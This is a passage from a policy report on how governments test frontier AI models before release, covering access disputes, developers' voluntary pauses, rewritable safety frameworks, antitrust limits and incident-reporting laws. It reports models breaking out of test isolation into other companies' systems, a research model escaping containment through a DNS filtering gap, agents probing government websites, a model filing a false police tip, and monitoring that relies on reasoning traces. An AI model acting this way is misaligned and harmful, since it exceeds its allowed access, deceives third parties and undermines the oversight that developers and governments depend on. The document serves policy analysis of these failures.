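Much of this would continue under a legal duty to provide access, since engineers and testers could still talk to each other. Candour would probably be most at risk under a compulsory system. That seems a good reason to keep voluntary channels open, but a weaker reason to rely on them alone. Voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer is willing to give it, and in September 2026 it turned out to depend on the developer's government too.

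### The dispute over British access

That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico reporting cited in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

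Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, offering it only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the White House request to three more models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. The companies did not confirm the account. If it is right, British testers did not get to examine these models before launch. Afterwards they could presumably use the public versions with the safeguards on, like any other customer.

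The American reasoning makes some sense. If a new model can break into government networks, the United States has an interest in patching those networks before more people get access, and each extra recipient adds a risk of leaks. But the policy made the better-funded British tester wait for the smaller American one. It also fitted badly with the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, in which the United States and Britain had agreed to advance the partnership between their testing bodies.

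The Telegraph reported that the administration reversed the request in October, according to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). UK AISI has since reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so access seems to have resumed.

While the White House's request was in effect, the British government had little recourse. Its memoranda don't legally bind the companies, and the US government isn't a party to them. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps have refused, since the request wasn't an order, but that would have been risky because the US government had blocked Anthropic's models three months earlier.

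### The independence of the US centre

A policy of American testing first also depends on the American centre being able to do the testing and report what it finds. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That request raises doubts about the centre's freedom to report its findings. In the same November story, carried by ABC News, the Associated Press put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

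Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A White House office can get a chief executive on the phone, which might be what the official needs with ten days left. But if the White House wants the launch to go ahead, it might ask the official to take the finding no further. An informal reporting line may leave no record of who received the result or what they decided.

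If the centre published its reviews regularly, such interference would be easier to spot. The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Companies choosing an AI model can't look up the centre's unpublished reviews the way car buyers can look up crash-test results.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It is mildly encouraging that a company with models to test wants the centre to be stronger, but more staff alone wouldn't get the reports published.

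### Models already in use inside the company

The agreements and the June order focus on the period before release. But a developer can use a new model internally long before offering it to anyone else. Its engineers might have the model write code or run experiments, perhaps with access to the company's own systems and before the public safeguards are ready. None of the published terms requires the developer to tell the government when internal use begins.

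The official with ten days left may therefore already be late in dealing with the model's use inside the company. If the model has been working there for two months, delaying its release will not stop that work. Keeping the model inside the company does reduce the risk from malicious customers, who can't reach it. It does less to prevent thieves from stealing the weights, or the model itself from causing harm, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked outsiders during testing.

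Voluntary arrangements can cover some internal use. CAISI has evaluated models that remained unreleased, and under the June order a developer can approach the government about a model still under development. Google DeepMind's promise to share signs of accelerating progress could also help, because a company may notice a new model speeding up the company's research before outsiders see the model. But in each case the government depends on the developer to come forward.

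The AI Security Institute has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after major changes. This could catch a dangerous capability before the developer's staff come to rely on the model. The developer usually knows first when a model has reached that point, so an agreement could require it to notify the testers.

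## When the developer decides whether to delay

Neither the testing agreements nor the June order can delay a launch, so the official with ten days left depends on the developer's willingness to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI both showed some willingness in 2026, but by their own accounts they were acting on problems they had found themselves. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to bad news from an official.

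### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic called it "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

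Anthropic made this decision itself for Claude Mythos Preview, and it withheld only the general release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes how a consortium of technology companies got the model through Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud business also offered it to an approved list of customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), priority goes to companies that are critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers. Defenders therefore got time to repair their code, while Anthropic kept some customers for the model.

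Anthropic set no end date for the delay. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it offered models this capable at scale, and that it planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model. Anthropic then widened access in steps. The announcements on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page include an extension of Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and the release of Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners.

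Outsiders could check quite a lot. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling commercially. UK AISI's tests supported the main claim about hacking. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off. But Anthropic alone would judge when the new safeguards were good enough.

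### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's August pause followed an accident in July, when the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

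The second trigger was Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the top level in the company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to release a model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

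OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which gives no outsider a vote, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

The company used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, and OpenAI won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

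Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI described the two-week pause after it had ended, so they could not have inspected the fixes before training resumed. The monitors also rely on reading the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) noted that research has found such reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

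The Critical rating did not keep Astra off the market. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. It judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI responded by preparing stronger safeguards for the release. Officials shouldn't assume that a developer will cancel a launch when a model reaches the company's highest danger level.

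### The September pause

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

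OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The pause became public on 25 September, a few hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new one.

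The pause ended on 1 October, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The restart seems to have become public about three weeks later, when Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) on 24 October. By then OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. As in August, the company itself decided that its fixes were good enough.

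OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days into the pause. The launches may be consistent with the pause, since the company had already trained both models. But stopping research for 11 days while launches go ahead doesn't show that a developer would delay a launch.

Outside scrutiny improved somewhat. OpenAI published a report on the escape. Separately, the evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the pause became public. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This came too late for the October restart, but it might let outsiders check the next one, which will probably come because OpenAI has said it expects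 to "hit pause" again.

During the pause, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An official could reasonably ask for the same kind of document before a launch.

### Promises that developers can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, two months before it held back Mythos Preview.

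Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Test results were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a confident claim of low risk but didn't establish high risk. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished.
- Governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
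- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, though its models at the time did not require outside review.

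Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth much. That seems too harsh, given that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview soon afterwards with no such pledge in place. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests is also fair, but uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a line is at least as good a reason for caution as for removing the pause, so competition seems to have been a major reason for removing it. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, so an official who plans to hold a developer to its own rules should check which version is in force.

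OpenAI's framework is flexible too. In 2025 the company added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the top threshold. The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI is writing them while its own model is under review.

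Other developers' frameworks vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison, found measures to make deployment safer in 12 published policies and rules for protecting model weights in 11. Only nine had capability thresholds. Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, had rules for protecting weights but no thresholds. Without a threshold, it is hard to see what test result would oblige a company to stop.

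Promises to tell governments are weaker still. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* says only that the company aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Anthropic's 2024 policy was firmer. It promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard but, like DeepMind's framework, gave officials no say in the release.

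### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can also leave a promise in place but disagree with its critics about whether it has kept it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, in which they called Google's late report "a troubling breach of trust". At the 2024 summit, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing, according to Fortune (2025). The lawmakers described the first model card as minimal and objected that Google would not confirm whether UK AISI had tested the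 model. In a statement quoted by TIME, Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models went through rigorous checks by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". However, it told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the March release. UK AISI therefore had no chance to find a problem while Google could still delay the launch.

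The lawmakers had the stronger case on disclosure. PauseAI's timeline shows that Google's April update mentioned external testers without naming them, and that later technical reports did not name them either. PauseAI considers this an explicit breach, and it is hard to disagree, since Google had agreed to disclose who they were. On lateness, PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the commitment's spirit. The commitment to publish had no deadline, which left Google a lot of room on timing.

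### Why releasing can be each developer's best choice

Executives at AI developers often say they can't slow down alone. A simple game between two developers shows why they might be right. Each has a model with a worrying test result and must choose to delay or release it. The numbers are illustrative and show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
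| **A releases** | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If A expects B to delay, A gets 8 by delaying too, but 10 by releasing and taking B's customers. If A expects B to release, A gets 3 by delaying and 5 by releasing. Releasing is better by 2 in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore release and get 5 each, although each would have gotten 8 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

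The result reverses if releasing is certain to bring a penalty of more than 2. With a penalty of 3, a developer whose rival delays gets 7 by releasing and 8 by delaying. If the rival releases, it gets 2 by releasing too and 3 by delaying. Both developers therefore delay, and neither pays the penalty.

The penalty has to be credible, though. If a company cares about its average result, a penalty of 10 with a 15% chance of enforcement lowers that result by only 1.5, which isn't enough to make it delay, but a 25% chance lowers it by 2.5, which is enough. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If it applies only to A, A delays and gets 3 while B releases and gets 10. American developers could complain of this disadvantage under a US law that doesn't apply to a Chinese competitor.

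### Where the game goes wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed voluntarily, although the game predicts that no developer ever will. One reason may be that releasing an unsafe model can hurt its developer. If a release carries a 20% chance of an incident that would lose the developer 15 through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, the expected loss is 3, and the developer does better to delay even without a government penalty.

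This fits OpenAI's pauses rather well. Its models had broken into another company's systems, and a Senate investigation followed. A developer has less to fear when its model helps a stranger attack a hospital, particularly if nobody can trace the attack to the model. The numbers in the table don't include the harm to the hospital.

Customers can also reduce what a developer loses by holding back. A developer that restricts its model to vetted buyers still earns some money and may gain a reputation for care. Suppose a developer that holds back alone gets 6 instead of 3. It now does better by holding back if its rival releases (6 against 5), but it still does better by releasing if its rival holds back (10 against 8). One developer will therefore probably hold back while the other releases.

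Something a bit like that happened in August, when OpenAI paused and Anthropic carried on. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That may have been true, but a company that would rather not pause has an incentive to believe it.

Repeated interaction also helps, because developers release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose each developer delays as long as the other does, but never delays again once the other has released without delay. A developer that stops delaying gets 10 in that round and 5 in every later round, instead of 8 in each. It does no worse by continuing to delay if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before.

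That condition is fairly easy to meet, but it assumes that rivals notice cheating quickly. They can see a launch the same day, but they can't easily see a training run or a new model in use inside the company. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the developer has to value each round at least 63% as much as the last. Cooperation is also harder if one company thinks the current race will decide the whole contest, because it then has little reason to care about later rounds.

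Relying on a developer's goodwill probably works best when the delay is short and the problem threatens the developer itself. OpenAI has completely paused training twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. Even these pauses set it back against competitors, by its own account in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The 2026 record contains no case of a developer giving up six months of sales because a government tester asked it to.

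### The antitrust obstacle to a joint delay

The developers could solve the game by agreeing to wait. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the frontier companies had already signed a joint letter on "pacing" the technology. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and agreements to hold back products are among the most suspect. In the game, both companies earn more by delaying together than by competing, as a court would expect of a cartel.

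On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim is weak on its face, because executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to anything, and companies are generally free to ask the government for stricter rules. A signed promise to delay a particular model would be much easier to challenge in court.

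Safety might not be a good defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem, and left such arguments to Congress. Developers could try to distinguish their case by pointing to a bad result for a specific model. A short delay to fix the problem would also look better than a general slowdown, though a company's lawyers would still worry.

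Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because each developer can already fix its own model or pause its own training, and a waiver would matter mainly for joint action. But a waiver for talks might not cover an agreement to delay. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

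The official could expose both developers to antitrust liability by telling each that the other will wait if it does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices. It would be safer to take the test result to each developer separately, ask it to decide about its own model, and carry no promises between them.

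A rule that applied to every developer would avoid the problem, since companies don't have to agree with each other to obey the same law. OpenAI has called both for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives. President Trump seemed to have little interest in government measures of this kind in September, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

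## Reporting duties: what must be disclosed, to whom and how fast

A developer that launches a model despite a bad test result may still have to give the government some information. California has required developers to report certain AI incidents since January 2026, New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has a similar requirement. But these laws focus on incidents that have already hurt someone, so the official's test result would probably not trigger an incident report under any of them.

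### Who must report, and how fast

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). California Assembly staff described SB 53 as "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the Act into line with California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

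All three laws define a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but in California and Illinois only large ones face a civil penalty if they don't. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train an enormous model in those states and not be fined for failing to report an incident.

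The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the exact deadlines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

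| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
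| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the Act | Yes, for safety staff, with wider protection under another state law | Yes, under the EU's whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

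Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, single out New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. Developers active in all three states will probably work to the shorter deadline, since they have little reason to write their reports twice. In California and Illinois, developers must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

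Under the code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but ten to report a death. One possible reason for the longer deadline for deaths is that it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to one. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

### Whether a bad test result counts

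SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

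California uses the same four categories. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions closely resemble California's and New York's.

Under these definitions, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the official's model, the developer would not have to file an incident report until the theft led to injury, death or a catastrophe. That seems too late, because the best time to warn people about a stolen hacking model is before the thieves use it. The EU code does better because it lists the theft of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches.

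Only the fourth category can apply before anyone gets hurt, and it doesn't fit the official's finding. The model in the example broke into a test network, which is a worrying skill, but it didn't deceive its developer. The category also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If testers test whether a model will lie to escape monitoring, and it does, the developer doesn't have to report it.

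A finding about behaviour in ordinary use, such as the escape of OpenAI's research model in September 2026, comes closer to meeting the definition. Nobody had set up the run to provoke an escape, so the exclusion for evaluations may not apply. However, a lawyer could reasonably argue that finding a gap in a filter isn't deception, or that contacting an outside chatbot didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. If OpenAI did send California a report, state law keeps it confidential, so outsiders can't learn how the company interpreted the definition.

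This fits rather badly with the lawmakers' stated aim. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *SB 53* (2025) that reporting helps the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Testing is the most likely way to discover such a capability, yet a test result alone does not trigger an incident report.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, as well as the theft of model weights. Either event counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. This definition would have covered some of the testing accidents of 2026, but not a test result showing only that a model had a dangerous capability. The amendments replaced it with one close to California's.

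There are decent reasons not to require developers to report test results. Developers run thousands of tests, many with ambiguous results, and a small state office would struggle to pick out the few that matter. A reporting duty might also make developers less willing to submit models for voluntary testing.

The problem of too many reports seems fixable. A law could require a report only when a model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework, which happens a few times a year at most. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra would have qualified. Developers might respond by raising their thresholds, but they would have to do so in a published document.

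European law also counts an event as a serious incident only if it causes actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment, or breaches EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But a European official would still hear about a bad test result from developers that sign the code, because they promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, including their evaluation results, before they put it on the market. Of all the duties here, this comes closest to requiring a developer to report a bad pre-release result to a government.

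### Published reports and internal use

The state laws require a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the day it launches each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The model cards that companies already publish can serve as this report.

The official may not find the test result there, because the Illinois law asks for assessments that the developer carried out under its own safety framework, and a government centre's test may not be one of them. The developer could perhaps write that a government body had tested the model for a week and leave out what the testers found. It can also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a finding about how a model breaks into networks is an obvious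 candidate. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, unless the description would itself give away too much.

The developer has less freedom to claim that its model is safe. California and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced "no serious cyber risks" after receiving the official's result would be taking a legal risk. The official could take the result to the state's attorney general if the testing agreement's confidentiality terms allowed it.

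Sharing an unreleased model with testers doesn't require a published report, because the Illinois law doesn't count access for evaluation as deployment. Use inside the company doesn't require one either, but large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from that use. In California and Illinois, these summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

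This partly covers the model that has already been in use inside the company for two months. But a quarterly summary might arrive well after a launch that is ten days away. The developer also writes the summary, and the state learns only about assessments the developer has made. Still, a summary of internal use is closer than an incident report to what the official has found, because it covers what the developer thinks could go wrong rather than what already has.

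Employees can tell the state more than the company is required to disclose. In California and Illinois, safety staff can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to wait for an incident, so an engineer who had seen the official's result could report it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. Here too, a monthly schedule is poorly suited to a launch in ten days.

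New York's final law omits provisions that were in earlier drafts, including whistleblower protection and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap if developers let them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and to a government body if the company's own governance fails. A government could then learn of a bad result before anyone was hurt. The heads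 of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators, but letting them report to a government would be a larger concession.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A minor case from 2026 illustrates what these laws would and wouldn't have done. On 18 July, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model it had released the year before. The model had to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders.

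Claude filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody noticed for ten weeks, until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Two days later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also described models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world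 impact. It said it had briefed the White House about the cases involving government websites and notified each agency.

The police, by contrast, called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They also said that technology companies must take all the steps needed to prevent such submissions.

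California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, and it almost certainly required no report. Nobody stole the model's weights, and nobody died or was injured. The model deceived the police, but the definition covers only deception of the developer. A made-up tip also doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Haiku 4.5 may not even be a frontier model, since it may have taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) puts it in the company's "small, fast model class".

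The result would have been the same under New York's and Illinois's laws had they been in force. In Europe, Haiku 4.5 would be more likely to count as a covered model because the threshold is lower, but a tip in a spam folder causes none of the harms that make an incident serious.

Suppose, though, that a state had treated the tip as a reportable incident. The deadlines would have run from the discovery on 28 September:

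| Law | Report due | Would telling the state on 7 October have met the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| California (15 days) | 13 October | Yes, with six days to spare |
| New York and Illinois (72 hours), if in force | 1 October | No, six days late |

So the shorter deadline would have made a fairly small difference. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done. No reporting deadline can shorten that period, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. Better monitoring might have shortened it. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

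The state laws wouldn't have required anyone to tell the Philadelphia police either. A Californian report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which would have had to decide whether to contact a police department in Pennsylvania. Under the 24-hour rule, a report can go directly to the police, but only when lives are at risk. If a detective had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, the developer probably still wouldn't have had to report it in the three states, since a wrongful arrest isn't a bodily injury. In an EU country, such an arrest might count as a serious incident because of its effect on fundamental rights.

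One false tip in a spam folder is a small harm, so it would be a mistake to design a law around this case. The more serious accidents of that summer are better evidence that the definition is too narrow. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and other models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models therefore didn't need to deceive Anthropic to reach those systems, and Anthropic reported no injuries, so the break-ins were probably not critical safety incidents under California law.

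### Enforcement and the size of the fines

New York and Illinois can't have penalised anyone yet, because their laws don't take effect until January. California's law is already in force, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and must do so in court.

In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The dispute concerned California's power to fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which is separate from the law's incident-reporting rules. Illinois will have the same power.

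If a developer's framework promises not to launch a model that crosses a certain threshold, and the test shows that the model has crossed it, the launch itself may be illegal. That could matter more to the official than the reporting duty. However, the developer can still change the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore change the framework one day, launch the model the next and publish the justification weeks later. A court might disapprove, but the law doesn't require a waiting period between the change and the launch.

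The state fines are small compared with the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the threshold for counting as large, earns California's maximum fine of $1 million in about 18 hours. OpenAI, with revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, earned that much in about 40 minutes, and earned the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in about two hours. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would have been about $390 million for OpenAI.

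A small fine may still be enough to get a report filed, because a short confidential report costs a company very little and its lawyers would rather send one than defend the omission in court. The fine is a much weaker deterrent when compliance is expensive. If delaying a launch costs $200 million, as in the earlier worked example, a company that cared only about money would break its framework and pay the $1 million. Bad publicity and the risk of private lawsuits probably do more than the fine to restrain it.

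### What officials can do with a report

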